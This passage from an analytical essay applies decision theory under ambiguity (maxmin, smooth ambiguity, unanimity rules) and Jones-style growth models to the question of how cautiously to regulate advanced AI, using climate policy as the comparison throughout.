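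The numbers come from judgement. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the year's lead, and judged that a regime of outside safety assessments would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause with no growth in computing power, and calculates the productivity that would produce the 40%. By this calculation, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure nobody has observed. A productivity of 0.69 is 69% of a quantity derived from two forecasts and an assumption about how they correspond.

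Gan notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower, and finds that the minimum productivity is the same whether the full-speed danger is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because the ceiling tightens in proportion. If the danger were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, with everything else unchanged, the first step would require a reduction by a factor of only about 4.4, and the minimum productivity would be about 0.21. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the regulator can keep the promise.

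The form of the result matters more than its numbers. The regulator must keep its promises at every productivity it cannot rule out, as a maxmin planner would if its model set contained all those values. Widening the set makes climate abatement more attractive in the standard case, but here, if the wider set includes values near zero, no rule can guarantee both promises.

The regulator can still choose whether the uncertainty falls on the hazard or on the delay. A ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary. In Gan's scenario, it uses up 25 months of lead if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival who needs one year to catch up would overtake in either case. Fixed shares of computing power make the dates certain but let the risk vary with productivity. Gan compares this choice to Weitzman's contrast between prices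 and quantities, which in climate policy is the choice between a carbon tax and a cap on emissions. Either climate instrument reduces warming, but fixed shares that slow AI development can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing.

Gan assumes that the company always obeys, the rival's pace does not respond, and assessors can measure the hazard. Relaxing these assumptions could overturn the result. The main scenario also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models become more capable. If half of it became useless along the way, the policy of learning first would need higher productivity than the fitted value, even in a version without step hazard.

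### Buying evidence on productivity

Safety productivity is unknown today, but evidence could reduce the uncertainty, and Gan's calculations estimate how much that evidence would be worth. If a regulator can rule out only values below 0.69, the guarantee sacrifices 13% of five-year service value. If the regulator can rule out everything below the fitted value, the loss falls to 4.1%, because the company can learn for 7.5 months instead of 12 and serve customers while it repeats its development path. This policy also leaves an 8% risk, because the company uses the better evidence to do less safety research. Raising the lower bound from 0.5 to 0.69 is worth even more, because it makes a previously impossible guarantee possible.

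A good reply to the claim that uncertainty about the means of control defeats the case for precaution is that developers can start reducing that uncertainty now. They can take a safety method that worked on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next, and record how often known failures return. Several rounds would show whether the protection carries over, which is the assumption Gan's result depends on most. Such tests cost little compared with a year without customers. They also resolve a kind of uncertainty that hardly arises for carbon dioxide, because avoiding a tonne of emissions is known to reduce warming.

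The reply has two weaknesses. First, recurring failures in tests are only a proxy for the chance of catastrophe, and inferring one from the other takes a judgement of the same kind as the 75%. Second, some planners would put no value on the evidence. If a perfect test could reveal which of the two earlier models was right before the planner had to decide, the planner would lose 14 under the treatable model and 50 under the untreatable one, an average of 32. Without the test, the best average is 34, so an expected-utility planner would accept up to 2 units of extra loss to have it. A maxmin planner who ranks whole plans in advance would accept none, because under the untreatable model the loss is 50 with or without the test.

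Barnett and colleagues found a similar pattern in climate policy, where moderate ambiguity aversion raised spending on research but extreme aversion weakened the incentive. Research into safety productivity therefore appeals most to planners who are somewhat averse to ambiguity but still give weight to the models in which the risk can be reduced. Evidence that safety methods do not carry over to stronger AI models would also be useful to these planners, as a reason to spend the next 4 units on resilience against recoverable harms or on an enforceable agreement not to build the stronger AI models.

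## Worst cases on both sides: the benefits of AI

In the examples so far, a planner who takes an unnecessary precaution loses only a few units of utility. This fits climate policy, because economists can roughly estimate the cost of cutting emissions, and that cost is small compared with the possible damage at high temperatures. But a society that slows AI also gives up some of AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth, and estimates of those benefits conflict as badly as estimates of the danger.

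### The price of caution

The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation estimated that cutting emissions enough to hold warming to 2°C would leave world output 1.3% to 2.7% lower in 2050 than under the policies of 2020. Output would at least double between 2020 and 2050 either way. These figures leave out the damage the cuts would prevent. The loss from 5°C of warming is 6.5% of output under DICE's standard damage function and 25% under Weitzman's.

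The comparison has weaknesses. The IPCC's range assumes that countries act together and start by 2025, and they have not kept to that schedule. The range also covers only one target, and the last part of the danger may cost far more to remove than the first. Sunstein expects that trying to eliminate the worst climate outcomes would require heavy spending immediately, which would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Ambiguity about abatement cost also lowers the best level of abatement, as Liu's results showed. But even at several times the IPCC's estimate, abatement would cost less than the loss at 5°C under Weitzman's function.

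The range is much wider for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites economists who expect AI to add a small or moderate amount to growth, and others who expect output to grow by 20% to 30% a year once machines can do all the work. Output doubles in about 40 years at 1.75% a year, the growth rate the paper assumes without such AI, and in less than three years at 30%. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) also considers medical benefits. In one version of its model, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has evidence that would establish the true values.

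AI might also defend people against other dangers, for example by designing vaccines and antidotes or helping to enforce nuclear disarmament. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that it could equally help people to make deadly pathogens or escalate a nuclear conflict, so it is uncertain whether AI would reduce these dangers or increase them.

Jones points out that AI's benefits and dangers probably come together, since an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. This matters for the Millner–Dietz–Heal condition. In the example with models S and D, the precaution saves 10 units under D and costs 4. If D is also the model in which AI is most useful, slowing AI might cost 12 there, and the precaution would do net harm in the model meant to justify it. By contrast, the cost of replacing a coal plant hardly depends on climate sensitivity.

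Delaying AI would postpone most of its benefits rather than forfeit them. Jones's figures allow a rough comparison, since the harms of disease and extinction can both be measured in deaths. If the delayed AI would have cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the people alive. A one-year delay would therefore save more of those people than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Counting future generations lowers that threshold. So does the fact that those who die during the delay tend to be older, unless the new medicine would have given them many more years.

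### Rawls's conditions for maximin

John Rawls, writing about justice, thought that maximin, the rule that ranks options by their worst outcome, makes sense only in special circumstances. According to Sunstein, Rawls named three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that "one can hardly accept". Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three hold to a high degree.

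Gardiner applied this to precaution with an example. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly take B, but might take A if they knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million. Gardiner argued that climate change meets Rawls's conditions. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) report growing support for a precautionary principle that applies only to possible catastrophes.

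| Rawls's condition | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Partly met, since physics narrows the range | Met |
| Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum | Roughly met if abatement costs a few percent of output | Doubtful |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Possibly met at high temperatures | Met if catastrophe is a realistic outcome |

Gardiner argued that the middle condition holds because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care little about that cost. They disagree partly because they have different levels of precaution in mind. A modest cut in emissions comes much closer to meeting the condition than an attempt to remove the worst case entirely.

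Jones's model helps to test the condition for AI. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year of life is

$$u(c)=7-\frac{1}{c}$$

where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of the American average. The average American has a utility of 6, and even unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone who consumes 30% as much has a utility of about 3.7, which unlimited consumption would nearly double. Rawls's condition is therefore plausible for rich people who expect AI to bring them more goods. It fails for poor people, and it fails for anyone whom a new treatment would save.

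Sunstein argues against maximin because eliminating the worst case may be costly and risky in itself, may destroy large benefits or "miracles", and may create new dangers of unknown probability. Slowing AI could have all three effects. Abatement is also costly, but it gives up no comparable miracle, and the new dangers it creates, such as a sudden rise in energy prices, are mostly familiar.

He also doubts that the rule is useful when Rawls's conditions hold. Everyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, so nobody needs a principle to justify doing so. The rule is controversial only when precaution is expensive, and then the condition about small gains fails. A society that faced a thousand possible catastrophes and followed maximin could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

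Economists often object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities. He prefers to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, but a government that can easily bear the loss should not. For AI, both amounts may be enormous, which is why the rule gives so little help.

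Past applications of maximin also suggest caution about using it. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the rule, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date, and aggressive regulation of the crops could have deprived very poor people of cheap food. Two bad examples do not discredit the rule, but Gardiner and Elster also thought they were guarding against disaster without giving up too much.

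### The legal case for regulating anyway

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. Treaties have since extended the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The paper contends that the principle also covers AI, and that the human right to life turns it into a duty to regulate.

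The strongest precedent for precaution comes from the climate negotiations. In 1991, when scientists were less sure than they are now that people were warming the planet, Vanuatu's ambassador rejected the call to wait for proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The same reasoning seems to apply to a loss of control over AI if irreversible harm could come before the evidence.

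Lawyers dispute how widely the precautionary principle applies. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that the principle's status in general international law was still under debate, and some scholars confine it to the environment. The phrase "cost-effective" in the Rio formula is a bigger problem for the comparison. Under that formula, uncertainty about the danger does not excuse inaction, but the measures must still be worth their cost, and for AI that cost is itself uncertain. The legal argument supports inexpensive safeguards, such as outside testing or a reliable way to shut systems down, much more strongly than it supports a long halt.

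### A model in which slowing AI is the danger

An opponent of precaution can also use maxmin expected utility. They can keep models S and D and add model P, for protection, in which AI is safe and would prevent some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Under P, slowing AI loses the usual 4 and also forfeits protection worth 25.

| | Model S | Model D | Model P | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
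| No precaution | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Precaution | −4 | −14 | −29 | −29 |

A maxmin planner who considered only S and D would adopt the precaution. If P is added to the set, the planner rejects the precaution, even though the evidence for D has not changed. Climate economics has no obvious counterpart to P, because no standard model implies that cutting emissions exposes people to a worse disaster than warming.

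The reversal is less complete than the table suggests if the planner can take any share $a$ of the precaution, with costs and effects proportional to $a$. The loss is then $20-6a$ under D and $29a$ under P. The worst-case loss is smallest where the two are equal, at an $a$ of about 0.57, and is about 16.6 there. The Millner–Dietz–Heal condition holds at first, when D is the worst model and precaution helps most under it. It fails once the precaution is large enough to make P the worst model. Model P is therefore an argument against extreme precaution, but it leaves a fairly strong case for a moderate amount.

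The type of benefit matters too. Suppose that AI would give people a gain worth 25 above their present lives, instead of saving them from a disaster. Going without precaution then scores +25 under the new model, and precaution scores −4. The planner forfeits just as much as under P, but the worst cases are −20 and −14 again, so maxmin adopts the precaution. Maxmin ignores forgone gains, however large, as long as life without them is tolerable. Someone who wants to use the rule against precaution must therefore argue that the world without advanced AI is dangerous, because arguing that AI would make a safe world richer doesn't change the result. People who find this unreasonable have a reason, close to Sunstein's, to reject maxmin.

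Full precaution does worse than none only if the protection it forfeits is worth more than 16 units. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that humanity would survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if natural dangers were the only ones, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. At the low end, that is about 3,000 years, or a 0.03% chance of extinction each year. Even if AI would remove all of this danger, a delay would have to last about 500 years to forfeit 16 units. At the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, it would have to last about 170 years. Model P therefore has little support as an objection to a pause of a year or two, unless there is evidence of a much greater danger that AI would soon avert.

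The finality of extinction also weakens model P if P concerns a disaster from which people would recover. If the planner counts future generations, the loss from the catastrophe under D may be far greater than 100. Once it exceeds 145, the loss under D without precaution exceeds 29, and full precaution is again the maxmin choice. But if AI would have prevented another cause of extinction, the loss from forgoing that protection grows in the same proportion, and finality favours neither side.

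Supporters of precaution can do the same by adding a model in which the chance of an AI catastrophe is 60%. Hopster requires imagined catastrophes to be minimally plausible, and the same requirement has to apply to models of what AI might prevent. The smooth ambiguity model is less sensitive to added models, because each counts only in proportion to its weight. With $\theta=0.2$ and a weight of 10% on D, the planner still adopts the precaution if P has a weight below about 0.8%. This gives some protection against far-fetched models, though a model with a weight of 1% can still reverse the policy.

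### Who has to justify a change

Bewley's unanimity rule, which allows a change only if it is better under every model, keeps whichever policy in the table above is already in place. If development is currently unrestricted, the rule rejects the precaution because adopting it loses 4 under S. If the precaution is already in place, the rule rejects abolishing it because that loses 6 under D.

Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, show how far this rule can differ from maxmin. Their planner chooses between business as usual and preparing for climate change. Preparing lowers consumption a century from now by 2% if warming is mild, and raises it by 20% if warming exceeds 5°C. Drawing on IPCC reports, they let the chance of severe warming range from 4% to 12%. Preparing is worthwhile if that chance exceeds a threshold between 6.4% and 8.1%,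 depending on risk aversion.

| Rule | Chance of severe warming that decides | Replaces business as usual? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 4% | Never |
| Expected utility | 7.5% | Only if risk aversion is 2 or higher |
| Maxmin | 12% | Always |

All three planners start from the same science, attitude to risk and weight on the future. Wider scientific disagreement makes the maxmin planner more willing to act and the unanimity planner less willing. In one set of runs, warming above 5°C would have to destroy 58% of consumption, rather than the assumed 22%, for the unanimity planner to act. The unanimity planner also accepts some abatement if the cost of the second path is halved to 1%.

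Chambers and Melkonyan chose the 2% and 20% inputs, so the exercise cannot settle climate policy, but it does undermine the idea that taking ambiguity seriously always leads to precaution. A distinction they borrow helps to explain the split. Other people cannot prove to the decision-maker that a maxmin choice is wrong, while the decision-maker can prove to everybody else that a unanimity choice is right. Governments have reason to want both properties, particularly when they restrict what people may do.

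The unanimity rule treats climate change and AI alike if the same kind of default applies to both. In Chambers and Melkonyan's model, the status quo is a path of consumption along which the climate changes. The equivalent default for AI is continued development, and the rule blocks precaution in both cases. If the default were instead today's climate and today's AI systems, emitters and AI developers would have to show that going further is better under every model, and the rule would favour precaution in both cases.

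There are reasons to use different conventions for climate and AI. People already depend on burning fuel, so a government that stops them takes away something they have, but nobody depends on an AI system that has not been built. Drug regulators treat new drugs in a similar way and do not let companies sell them until they have been shown to be safe, whereas companies can release most software without approval. A default for AI also becomes harder to change once a system is in wide use, because withdrawing the system harms its users and the unanimity rule will tend to protect it. A government that wants the cautious default would therefore have to set it before release.

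### What expected utility recommends without ambiguity aversion

Jones asks how much risk of extinction an ordinary expected-utility planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler version of the model, AI raises consumption by a rate $g$ for each year of use and brings a chance $\delta$ of extinction. The planner should go on using it as long as

$$\delta\,v(c)\le g$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes American consumption to be about $40,000 a year and a year of life to be worth about $250,000, so $v$ is about 6. If $g$ is 10%, the planner accepts a yearly risk of up to about 1.7%.

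With logarithmic utility (risk aversion of 1) and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner uses the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never uses it. With risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. The planner stops because, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people care more about survival as they get richer.

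The fuller version treats extinction as a single risk at the moment of adoption and finds the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For planners with risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, but longer lives justify a great deal. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table allows.

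*The Economics of p(doom)* uses a similar method and finds a much lower limit on acceptable extinction risk. With risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 30% a year, its planner accepts AI only if the one-off chance of extinction is below 0.28%. With risk aversion of 2, the limit is about 0.001%. Even a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

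The strict limits come mostly from the paper's assumption that death has the same utility as bare subsistence. Its published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. The case for spending much more on safety is more robust, because it holds with logarithmic utility, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption.

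Neither model includes ambiguity aversion, but adding it to Jones's gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose that risk aversion is 2 and AI brings growth but no medical gains, so the limit on acceptable extinction risk is 4.9%. The planner puts three quarters of the weight on a model with a 1% risk of extinction and one quarter on a model with a 12% risk. The average risk is 3.75%, so an expected-utility planner goes ahead. If a future without the AI is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0, a smooth-rule planner with $\theta=0.1$ treats the same beliefs as a known risk of about 5.1%, and refuses. Ambiguity aversion changes the decision here, but it is equivalent to adding only 1.4 percentage points of risk, while raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the limit by 30 points.

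Ambiguity about the benefits can matter more. An expected-utility planner who thinks AI is equally likely to halve the death rate or leave it unchanged accepts a risk of up to about 19%. A maxmin planner assumes no medical gains and accepts only 4.9%. Ambiguity aversion favours precaution here because life without the AI is the known option, like the urn with 50 red balls. If the set of models also included one in which people without AI face a 1% chance of extinction that AI would have prevented, the maxmin limit would rise to just under 6%.
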